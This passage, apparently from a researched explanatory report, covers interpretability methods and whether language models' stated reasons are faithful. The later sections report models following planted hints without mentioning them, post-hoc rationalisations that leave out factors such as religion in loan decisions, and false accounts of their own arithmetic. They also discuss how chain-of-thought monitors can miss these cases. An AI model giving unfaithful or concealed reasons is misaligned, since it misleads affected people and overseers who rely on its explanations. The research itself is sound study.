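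Besides the OpenAI model, they tested an ordinary dense model, Pythia-70m, and two models trained on simple stories, one sparse and one dense. The story models come from work by Drori (2026), whose title describes weight-sparse circuits as possibly "interpretable yet unfaithful".

| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 9.6% |
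| Dense story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 0.4% |

The comparison between the story models is the most informative, because they have the same design and training text. Sparse training clearly helped, but 85% of the non-zero weights in the OpenAI model still have no reliable rule. Some of them may follow a pattern that these rules cannot express, such as whether a phrase refers to a person. Switching between four language models to write the rules changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, though the four tested models always ranked in the same order. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that a rule shows when a weight matters, not what it computes.

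### What sparse weights cost

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code and found that the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. This comparison doesn't account for computing power, and the sparse model needs far more of it to reach that loss.

For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. For example, training can find a better arrangement of one million non-zero weights among 100 million possible positions than among 10 million, and each neuron ends up with fewer connections.

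A developer could in principle make up for the lost performance with a larger model, but this takes a lot of computation, even though most of the weights are zero. AI chips are fast because they multiply whole blocks of neighbouring numbers. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second this way and about 60 trillion any other way. Because the non-zero weights are scattered, the chip must either multiply blocks made up mostly of zeros or skip the zeros and work the slower way. Training also has to calculate updates for all the zeroed weights, in case some of them need to become non-zero again.

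Gao and colleagues expect that better software could make sparse models considerably more efficient. But they think that even chips designed for sparse models could not match the efficiency of dense ones, because moving each weight separately to the right place takes extra wiring. They consider it unlikely that sparse models will ever be as capable as the best dense models. Keeping sparse models interpretable is already difficult beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

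They hope instead to use sparse models to understand dense ones. In a first attempt, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate the internal state of one into that of the other. They then changed the sparse model's internal representation of the quotation type from double to single, and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect.

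If this works for larger models, people could keep using the dense model and read the sparse one to understand it. But the sparse model would then be a surrogate, and Rudin's objection would apply, since it could be readable and still represent the dense model inaccurately.

### A layer of concepts before the output

Guide Labs kept its language model, Steerling-8B, dense and added a layer of named concepts just before the output. With eight billion parameters, the model is far larger than OpenAI's sparse models. Its design is based on the concept bottleneck of Koh and colleagues, but a model that writes about any subject needs many more concepts than one that grades knee X-rays.

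Some earlier concept lists for text covered only a single task, such as sorting news into sport and business. Another had 40,000 general entries, but each was a single word, and many topics need more than one. To make a list that was both broad and detailed, Guide Labs split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages and had a language model tag each passage. This produced about 14 million different tags. A program grouped similar tags, discarded groups that made little sense and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then used these concepts to label all 1.5 trillion tokens of the training text.

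These labels are imprecise. Another language model rated their relevance to new passages at an average of 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5. Guide Labs also ran a small study in which nine people saw only the words most typical of a concept. In 55% of their responses, they judged that the words formed a recognisable idea, and in 17% they called them incoherent or noisy. In a second stage, eight people gave the automatic names for concepts an average rating of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other participants had written. The automatic names are reasonable, but these results don't show whether the trained model uses the concepts as their names suggest.

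When an ordinary transformer reaches its last step, it has a list of numbers, h, for the position it is working on. It takes a weighted sum of h for every possible token, and the results are scores that it converts into probabilities. Steerling first divides h into three parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

Each named concept has a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers. The model estimates how likely the concept is to be present, as a number between 0 and 1, and multiplies the direction by that estimate. Unnamed concepts work the same way, except that training finds them without labels. The residual is whatever the named and unnamed concepts don't account for.

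Because the last step only takes weighted sums, the score for any token is a sum of separate contributions. Suppose Steerling is about to write "mortgage". The concept "personal finance" might add 2.1 to the score, "legal documents" 0.4, the unnamed concepts 1.0 and the residual 0.5, for a total of 4.0. A person can read these numbers much like the contributions in a GAM.

Training rewards the model for predicting text and for matching the concept labels. It also randomly drops parts of the residual so that the model cannot depend on it too heavily. To reduce leakage, training often replaces the model's own concept estimates with the labels, especially early on.

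Users can also strengthen or remove a concept. Adding its direction to the network's internal state makes the model write more about it. Removing a concept is harder. When Guide Labs subtracted the contribution of "academic and commercial publishing", unrelated words such as "breakpoints" became more likely, because they had pointed in the opposite direction from the concept. The company now lowers only the word scores that the concept had raised.

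### Tracing an output to words and training texts

Steerling also links its output to words in the input. In tests that delete words, a model's output may change simply because the damaged text is unusual. Training helps Steerling with this problem. It is a diffusion language model, trained to fill in hidden tokens, several at a time, instead of always predicting the next one, so inputs with hidden words resemble its training data.

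Guide Labs calculates these attributions with Integrated Gradients, using a hidden token as the reference. The company says that the model was trained on every step between the hidden token and the real word. This claim seems too strong, because those steps are blends of the two, and in training a token is either hidden or visible. A hidden token is a better reference than the usual ones, but the other weaknesses of Integrated Gradients remain.

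The system retrieves the training passages that most resemble the output, based on a numerical summary of each. Guide Labs says this shows similarity, not influence. A retrieved passage may have had no effect on what the model learned, and the passage that did may look quite different.

### What the concept layer costs

The concept layer accounts for about 4% of Steerling's parameters, but the same layer would make up about 89% of a model with ten million parameters. Doubling the length of h doubles the size of the concept layer but roughly quadruples the rest of the network, so Guide Labs expects the share to fall below 1% in the largest models.

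To measure the effect on performance, the company trained two kinds of language model, each with and without the concept layer. One kind predicts the next token, and the other uses diffusion like Steerling. The amount of computing power, C, varied by a factor of about 1,000. The lowest loss at each level roughly followed the formula

loss = a × C^α

where a and α are constants for each kind of model. A more negative α means that the loss falls faster as computing power grows.

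| Kind of model | α without concepts | α with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

With 1,000 times more computing power, the diffusion model's loss would fall by 31% without concepts and by 39% with them. Guide Labs describes the effect of adding concepts as a small, fixed offset rather than a growing penalty.

Guide Labs suggests that the concept layer takes up so much of the smallest models that it holds them back. This explanation is more likely than the literal reading of the figures, in which models with concepts improve faster and eventually overtake the others. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the performance loss from the layer does not grow with scale in the range tested. It gives little indication of how large the loss is in a model as large as Steerling, because the comparison has no version of Steerling without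 the layer.

Guide Labs also used the small models with concepts to predict Steerling's loss. The actual loss was 2.72, close to the predicted 2.61 but slightly worse.

The company reports that Steerling's average score on standard benchmarks is within about 10% of the scores of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times more computing power for training. That is a respectable result for a model with a concept layer, but this comparison cannot show whether the gap comes from the concepts, the shorter training or the use of diffusion.

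### Why the two costs are so different

OpenAI's method restricts every step of the calculation, so a person can trace how the model chooses a closing quotation mark, from the opening mark through each weight to the output. Steerling might attribute the same choice to a concept such as "text strings in code", but this would not show how the network computed that concept, because everything below the concept layer is an ordinary dense transformer. Guide Labs acknowledges this. It promises answers to particular questions about an output and does not claim that people can understand the whole model.

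The concept layer also reduces the network's performance very little, partly because of how the residual is defined. The residual is whatever the concepts leave over, so the three parts always add up to h. When Steerling generates text without steering, its last step therefore receives the same numbers it would have received without the split. The contributions would add up exactly even if the concepts were meaningless, so exact sums are no evidence that the explanation is informative.

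### How much of the output comes from named concepts?

The explanation is informative only if the named concepts carry much of the prediction. Guide Labs measures what it calls concept contribution by ignoring the signs of the contributions and calculating

(named + unnamed) / (named + unnamed + residual)

For Steerling, the average is 0.876, so the residual accounts for about 12%. But this figure combines named and unnamed concepts, and Steerling has many more unnamed ones. The average would be the same whether named concepts made up 80% of the total or only 8%, and someone reading an explanation needs to know which.

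Ignoring the signs can also be misleading. Suppose the named concepts add 3 to the score for a word, the unnamed concepts subtract 3, and the residual adds 0.85. The measure is then 6/6.85, or 0.876, even though the concepts cancel out and the final score of 0.85 comes entirely from the residual. This case is extreme, but it shows that a high value does not guarantee that the concepts decide the output.

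Leakage can make even the contribution of a named concept misleading. In Guide Labs' example, a "sports" concept also carries hidden information about gender.

Concept contribution is one of four measures that Guide Labs chose. Training directly lowers two of the others, the error in detecting concepts and the overlap between named and unnamed concepts. For the fourth, a language model rates how well a concept's name fits the words that the concept makes most likely, and Steerling scores 3.77 out of 5. All four measures improved with computing power in the smaller models, which *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* presents as evidence that larger models become easier to understand. The improvement mainly shows that training achieved what it was set up to achieve. Steerling itself did slightly worse than the trend's predictions of 0.915 for concept contribution and 3.87 for the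 fit of the names.

Independent researchers could test the explanations more directly by removing the unnamed concepts and the residual and seeing how well Steerling still writes with the named concepts alone. They could also train a small version with shuffled concept labels, much as Tapli and colleagues gave an image network random words for concepts. If concept contribution stayed as high, a high contribution would not be evidence that the names mean anything.

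## Do language models give their real reasons?

OpenAI and Guide Labs had to train special models to make them readable, but a bank that uses an ordinary language model can ask it why it rejected an applicant. The answer may be a post-hoc rationalisation, as when Claude Sonnet 4 cited an applicant's debts and left out religion. It is hard to find out how often this happens, because nobody can look up a model's real reasons and compare them with the ones it gives.

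### Reasons before and after the answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend only on the text before it. If a model assessing a loan application writes "reject" and then an explanation, the explanation cannot have affected the decision. The model produces the explanation as it does any other text, by predicting words that fit, and its training text includes many reasons people have given for refusing loans. Ordinary training does not check whether the stated reason matches the calculation that led to "reject".

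A language model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so the chain of thought can affect the answer. But the answer can also depend directly on the input. When a model assesses an application, for example, the applicant's postcode might make it more likely to reject her, even if its chain of thought discusses only her debts. Developers usually train models to reason by rewarding correct answers, which does not directly reward an accurate account of how the model reached them.

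To make a chain of thought faithful by construction, a developer would have to ensure that the answer can come only from the written steps. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes such a design by Lyu and colleagues, in which a language model translates a question into a computer program and running the program gives the answer. This works only for questions that a program can answer, and the model that writes the program is still a black box. If it wrote a program that rejects applicants whose debt payments exceed 40% of their income, the applicants would know the rule but not why the model chose 40%.

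### The hint test

Since researchers cannot observe a model's real reasons, they plant one. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say B. Then they ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. If the model switches to D, the hint was probably the cause. Researchers keep only these cases and count how often the chain of thought acknowledges the hint:

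faithfulness rate = cases that acknowledge the hint / cases in which the hint changed the answer

Turpin and colleagues published an early version of this test in 2023. Some of their prompts contained worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern, and others attributed an answer to an authority figure. According to Young, these cues systematically changed the models' answers to hard reasoning questions, but the chains of thought did not mention the cues.

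In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Young reports that when the hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

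Chen and colleagues also found that rewarding correct answers improved these rates only modestly before they levelled off. When training made models exploit hints more often, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. The second result is more worrying because it suggests that training can change what a model does without changing the reasons it gives.

### Rates for newer models

Young gave 498 questions to 12 models with publicly available parameters, several of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. Five of his six kinds of hint added text to the question, and these changed the answer to the hinted option in 10,276 of 29,880 attempts, or 34%. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the chain of thought as relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Young also used a second classifier, which searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other language models.

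| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
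| Somebody obtained this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Models acknowledged hints that suggested cheating more often than hints that applied social pressure, at least according to Claude Sonnet 4. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A monitor that reads chains of thought may therefore detect a model using a stolen answer key but miss one deferring too much to a customer.

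The two classifiers disagree most when the hint is a professor's opinion. Many chains of thought probably mention the opinion and then argue for the same answer on other grounds. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Claude Sonnet 4 does not if the argument doesn't seem to depend on that opinion. An auditor who only wants to know that the hint was there would prefer the keyword search's higher figure, while someone who wants to know what decided the answer would prefer the lower one.

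Some of the changed answers may also have been unrelated to the hint. The sixth hint only reordered the options so that the planted answer came first, and the model switched to that answer in 186 cases, about 3% of attempts. If models switch that often by chance, more than a quarter of the 650 cases in the first row could be chance switches. A model would be right not to mention the hint in those cases, so 35.5% may be too low.

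Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. He attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The difference is therefore not good evidence that models became more faithful between 2025 and 2026. Comparisons within one study are more reliable, and they show large differences between models. The table gives the rates for six of the twelve models, with separate, simpler keyword counts for the chain of thought and the final answer.

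| Model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords in chain of thought | Keywords in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash (StepFun) | 75.3% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (Alibaba) | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash (ByteDance) | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

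Model size does not explain the differences. GPT-OSS-120B uses about a seventh as many parameters per token as DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale but has nearly the same rate.

Across all 12 models, the keywords appeared in an average of 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. Young interprets this as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that final answers to multiple-choice questions are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, the result matters to the applicant because a bank would probably show her only the final answer.

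Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, on 60 questions that each model could usually answer without help. He compared how often each model chose a particular option with and without a hint pointing to it. Every model more often followed a simple hint without mentioning it than chose the same option with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 points for GPT-5.5.

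With so few questions, each figure could easily be off by ten points. The result for GPT-5.5 is also hard to interpret because developers of closed models often release only a summary of the chain of thought, which may omit a hint that the full text mentions.

Dhoot distinguishes how often a model follows hints from how often it discloses having done so. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but was average at disclosing them, while GPT-5.5 followed them only moderately often but disclosed them least. The faithfulness rate measures only disclosure, but a bank also needs to know how often an improper factor changes a decision.

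### Is an omission a false explanation?

A chain of thought that leaves out the hint may still describe other things that affected the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the hint test can mistake an incomplete explanation for an unfaithful one. A neural network does many calculations in parallel, so a few sentences can describe only some of them. The paper warns that training models to pass the test may teach them to mention hints without describing their other reasons any better.

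The paper's title is a reply to *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which reviews earlier experiments and concludes that chains of thought are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. The two papers apply different standards, so both can be right about the evidence. No explanation in words could include everything, but the hint test selects cases in which one known factor changed the answer. If that factor is the applicant's religion, an explanation that omits it leaves out what she most needs to know, even if the rest is true.

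### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The hint test shows that something the explanation left out affected the answer, but not what happened inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They built a more readable imitation of part of the network from 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a concept. For each prompt, they drew a graph of how the active features affect one another. The graph describes the imitation, so they checked it by suppressing or activating the same features in Claude.

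When Claude completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, an attribution graph leads from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then to "Austin". Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features made Claude answer "Sacramento". The model can therefore take an intermediate step without writing it down, so a chain of thought need not contain every step.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the approximate size of the sum, while another computes its last digit exactly. If the estimate puts the sum between 90 and 99, for example, and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95.

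If somebody asks Claude how it got 95, it describes the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. Claude used a different method. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of adding without written steps.

People also sometimes give reasons that aren't the real causes of their behaviour. In an experiment Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the rightmost pair. They said they had chosen it for its quality and denied that position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with common beliefs about what causes it, so an observer could have guessed the same reasons. This resembles Claude's account of addition, but the resemblance doesn't show that the causes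 are the same.

In the addition example, Claude explained its answer after giving it. If it had written out the carrying first, the digits on the page could have been part of the calculation. Anthropic found both faithful and unfaithful chains of thought in other problems. When Claude wrote out how to find the square root of 0.64, features for the square root of 64 were active, as its text implied. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

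The missing calculation is weaker evidence than the backward reasoning, because the method captures only a fraction of what the network does. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. The examples show that Claude can give a false account of its reasoning, but not how often it does. Anthropic's researchers also needed a few hours to understand each graph, even for prompts of tens of words, so a bank could not check its loan decisions this way.

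### When the answer depends on the written steps

The hints in these tests are easy to follow. A model that reads "the answer is D" can choose D without mentioning the hint. But if a hint requires a long calculation, the model may have to write down the steps to use it, where a reader can see them.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tests this idea. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave two Claude models and one Qwen model mathematics problems they could not solve on their own, along with clues to the answers. The answers were whole numbers and the problems were not multiple choice, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles hidden in emails.

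For each clue, METR measured whether the model could work it out without a chain of thought. When the model could not, its chain of thought almost always showed how it had used the clue. Among 21,272 such attempts, METR found only three in which a model may have both hidden the steps and failed to mention the clue.

This result uses what METR calls relaxed faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and a model writes that it multiplied 8 by 2 in a dream, then adds 7 and answers 23. The model has shown every step of the calculation but given a false source for the numbers. METR counts this as faithful in the relaxed sense but not in the strict sense, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue. By the strict standard, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues.

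METR also gave another language model each problem and chain of thought, without the clue, and asked whether the first model had used one. It was right in 99.3% of the cases with a clue and 96.2% of those without one. It detected about 99% even when the clue was so simple that the first model didn't need to write anything about it, since a correct answer to a hard problem is suspicious without a proper derivation.

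The detector's alarms would be less reliable if few answers relied on a clue. If 100 of 10,000 answers did, it would catch 99 of them but also raise about 376 false alarms, so only about one alarm in five would be correct. Loan decisions are also harder to check than mathematics, where a missing step in a proof is easy to notice. High debts are a sensible reason to refuse a loan whether or not they were the real reason.

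METR's prompts pushed the models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often than usual. Dhoot's tests support the same conclusion without pushing the models this way. One of his complex hints gives the answer as (X + D) mod 4, the remainder when X + D is divided by 4, with letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder is 2 and the answer is C. With hints like this, even the worst model chose the hinted option without showing its work only 5 percentage points more often than it chose that option with no hint.

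However, models can do more and more without writing out their steps. Dhoot found that most models needed a chain of thought to multiply two large numbers and find the remainder after dividing by 4, but that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did not. The result probably overstates their skill, because the remainder depends only on the last two digits of each number, so a model can skip most of the multiplication. It also shows how hard it is to predict which tasks require written steps, since researchers can overlook a shortcut that makes them unnecessary.

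Researchers can also test whether an answer depends on a chain of thought by changing the chain. Lanham and colleagues cut chains short or inserted mistakes into them, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, it probably did not depend on the chain. According to Young, the effect of these changes varied considerably between tasks.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measure legibility and coverage, accepting that they cannot measure faithfulness directly. A chain of thought has full coverage if it contains all the reasoning a user would need to reach the model's answer. They had a language model score chains that led to correct answers on difficult problems. Five reasoning models scored between 95% and 99% for coverage.

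These scores show that the written reasoning was enough to reach the answer, much as sufficiency does for highlighted words, but not that the model used it. Emmons and colleagues chose difficult problems because models probably need written steps to solve them. On easy problems, even a complete chain of reasoning could be a rationalisation. Deciding that a debt ratio is too high is easy for a language model, so these results are less reassuring for the loan applicant than for someone checking a proof.

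### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider does?

Hint tests may also become less useful as models improve. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that newer models are harder to mislead, which leaves fewer cases to count. Its alternative, simulatability, can be used even on a model that ignores every hint. Dhoot's result for GPT-5.5 suggests that not every model has become harder to mislead yet.

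For this test, the researchers used seven collections of data, most of them records about people, such as patients or employees. A language model made a prediction about one person and explained it. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar person, with and without reading the explanation. To compare models that are easy to predict with ones that are hard, the study divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

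(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% removes a third of the errors. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, self-explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* cites another positive result from *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which describes a related experiment that also includes human participants.

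An explanation might help because an outsider could have guessed it, which is the reason Nisbett and Wilson gave for people. To test this, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, self-explanations removed 35.9% of errors and the replacements removed 31.7%. Self-explanations did better in all five families tested, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

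Self-explanations have a small but consistent advantage over explanations from an outside model, even when the outside model is stronger. The outside model's explanations achieved between 88% and 95% of the benefit, so most of it comes from stating a sensible reason for the answer, which requires no special information about the model that gave it. The rest may come from self-knowledge or from similarity, since a model will probably be better at guessing the reasons for an answer if it would have given that answer for the same reasons.

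Some explanations made predictions worse. Depending on the model, between about 5% and 15% were so misleading that all five predictors were wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, and its stated reason was that it should not actively intervene when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so that principle cannot have been the whole reason for its first choice.

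Explanations helped least with moral dilemmas like this one, where they removed only 6% of errors, compared with 43% for diabetes predictions. On income predictions, changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, but changes in race or sex did not. The study concludes that models are mostly bad at describing how they use the relevant factors and are not hiding social bias. That may be true on average, but Arcuschin and colleagues' tests on loan applications show that a model's explanation can also omit religion when religion changes its decision.

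### Training a model to describe its own computations

Ordinary training does not reward accurate self-explanations, so researchers have tried adding a reward for them. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used existing tools to measure facts about a model, then trained a copy of the model to state those facts in words. They trained a separate copy for each of three kinds of question.

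The first kind of question is about what a feature inside the model represents. If a feature is active for "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the right description might be "city names". The explainer receives the feature as a list of numbers, inserted into its input where a word would normally go, and learns to produce the description.

Another kind of question is about how changing the model's internal state affects its answer. For example, the model reads "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace part of its internal activity with the activity that "Rome is the capital of" would have produced. The explainer has to predict whether the answer changes, and if so, to what.

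The last kind is a version of the hint test. The model answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explainer has to predict how the answer would change without it. Li and colleagues can check the prediction by removing the hint and running the model again.

They tested the explainers on cases that had not appeared in training. In the table, the score for features measures similarity to the reference description on a scale out of 100. The other scores are the percentage of answers that were exactly right.

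| What the explainer describes | Model explains itself | Other model explains it | Model explains itself without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Changes to Qwen3-8B's internal state | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Effect of a hint on Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted in only 8.6% of cases that the hint made a difference, although it did in about half. Training that rewarded correct reports raised the score from 8.9% to 83.4%. A model can therefore learn to report the effect of a hint, and the failure in ordinary hint tests is not a fixed limit of language models.

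Llama-3.1-8B learned to describe its own features with relatively little training. With 1,024 examples per layer, less than 1% of the available features, it reached 71% of its final score. Qwen3-8B, trained on the same examples to describe Llama's features, reached 35% of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

The reference descriptions are imperfect, because another automatic method produced them. Li and colleagues read 100 of the explainer's descriptions that had scored zero and found that only about 27% were clear errors by the explainer. One feature, for example, was active for phrases such as "rather than". The explainer correctly described it as marking contrasts, while the reference description was about computational processes.

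The explainer was trained on single features, but it also generalised to the harder task of describing the model's entire internal state at one word. Li and colleagues used each description to predict where similar activity would occur, and the predictions had an average correlation of 0.50 with the real activity. Copying the description of the most similar training example gave 0.39, and the trained Qwen3-8B gave 0.21. For the difference between two internal states, the explainer's correlation fell to 0.32.

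This is good evidence that the explainer learned more than a list of descriptions. But Li and colleagues did not test whether learning to answer one kind of question helps it answer another. An explainer that can report how "Hint: A" affects an exam answer may not be able to report how an applicant's religion affects a loan decision.

### Is this self-knowledge?

Li and colleagues conclude that a model has "privileged access" to its own workings, because it learns to explain itself better than another model learns to explain it. They acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense. Training changes the explainer but not the model it describes, so the two are no longer identical.

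Their results for features also suggest that the explainer doesn't have to be the same model as the one it describes, as long as the two are similar. Llama-3-8B, an earlier version, scored 77.0 for describing the features of Llama-3.1-8B, which is no worse than the 76.2 that Llama-3.1-8B scored for itself. The larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a translation between the two models' internal states. The explainer apparently needs to be able to interpret the internal states it receives.

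The hint results have another possible explanation. A copy of Qwen3-8B can predict what Qwen3-8B would answer without the hint by working out its own answer, which will usually be the same. This requires no information about how the hint affected the original calculation. Similarly, a person could predict her twin's choices by asking what she would choose herself, without knowing why either of them would choose it.

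Someone who wants accurate explanations may not need to know whether they come from a model's self-knowledge or from the explainer's similarity to the model it explains. Relying on similarity has a practical advantage, because a bank could leave its lending model unchanged and train a copy to explain it. Other researchers are working on models that explain other models. Li and colleagues cite Karvonen and colleagues (2026), who train language models as general-purpose explainers of internal activity.

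A trained explainer can still be wrong, and its wrong answers may sound as confident as its right ones. Li and colleagues recommend checking its explanations against experiments on the model when the stakes are high. For a single loan refusal, the bank can easily do this by changing the suspected factor and running the model again. The explainer would be more useful for suggesting which of many possible factors to test.

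## Does explaining itself in words make a model weaker?

A language model's stated reasons can be false, and producing them may also change how well the model does its job. In a 2018 test, networks that explained themselves before answering were slightly less accurate than one that only answered. Today's language models often do better on hard problems when they write out their steps first. However, people can't always follow the text that leads to the most correct answers, and some newer models need less of it.

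### Explaining first and answering first

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) used about 570,000 pairs of sentences. A network has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, a sentence about an adult holding a stick contradicts one about an adult walking away empty-handed. The researchers had 6,325 crowd workers explain the correct answers in words. The explanation for this pair was that holding a stick means using your hands.

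They then compared several designs. An ordinary network only chose an answer. An answer-first network chose an answer and then wrote an explanation for it. In the explain-first design, one network read the sentences and wrote an explanation, and a second network chose an answer from that explanation alone.

| Design | Correct answers | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 84.01% | – |
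| Answer first | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explain first | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explain first, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

Answering first left accuracy unchanged, but only about a third of the explanations were correct. Explaining first lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 2.4 percentage points and produced better explanations. Camburu and colleagues marked the explanations by hand for only 100 test cases, so each design's share of correct explanations could be off by ten points. They also tuned the answer-first network for accurate answers and the explain-first networks for good explanations, so the designs differed in more than order.

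The loss of accuracy probably came from bad explanations, because the answering network chose correctly 96.8% of the time when it received explanations written by people.

Having to explain an answer also makes shortcuts harder to use. A network that saw only the second sentence of each pair got 66 of 100 answers right, because words such as "nobody" are common in contradictions. When the researchers trained such a network to write explanations instead, only about 7 of 100 were correct. They conclude that a correct answer from the explain-first design is more likely to rest on the right reasons. This is plausible, but a network could still guess "contradiction" from the word "nobody" and write a sentence that sounds like an explanation of one. The answering network could then treat the wording as a code for the answer, as in the beer-review example.

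### Why writing out steps can help

Large language models solve multi-step problems more accurately when they explain their reasoning first. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites Wei and colleagues (2022), who found that language models answer more accurately when prompted to write a chain of thought.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence before it produces a token. Writing down an intermediate result gets around this limit, because the model can read the result back and start the next step from it. Suppose Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. To find the father's age, a model that has already written "Shawna is 9" only has to multiply 9 by 5. It might manage both steps without writing anything,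 just as Claude got from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but twenty such steps would be much harder.

A chain of thought also differs from the explain-first design in e-SNLI because the model still has the question as input when it answers, so the text can add information without removing any.

Written steps should help most with mathematics, logic puzzles and programming, where each step depends on earlier ones. They should help little on tasks that take only a step or two, such as recalling a capital city or checking whether debt payments exceed 40% of income. The set of tasks that benefit changes as models improve, as Dhoot's multiplication test suggested.

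Extra steps can even make a model less accurate, since each one is a chance to make a mistake. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it gets all 20 right only 82% of the time.

Written steps also take computing power, because the model has to run once for every token. If it writes 500 tokens before a one-word loan decision, it does roughly 500 times as much work after reading the application. For a simple decision, this extra work might add little accuracy.

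### The legibility tax

A chain of thought that makes a model more accurate may still be hard for people to check. Legibility is how easily a person or a weaker model can follow and check a piece of reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from whether the reasoning describes how the model reached its answer. A clear and correct solution is legible even if the model found the answer in another way.

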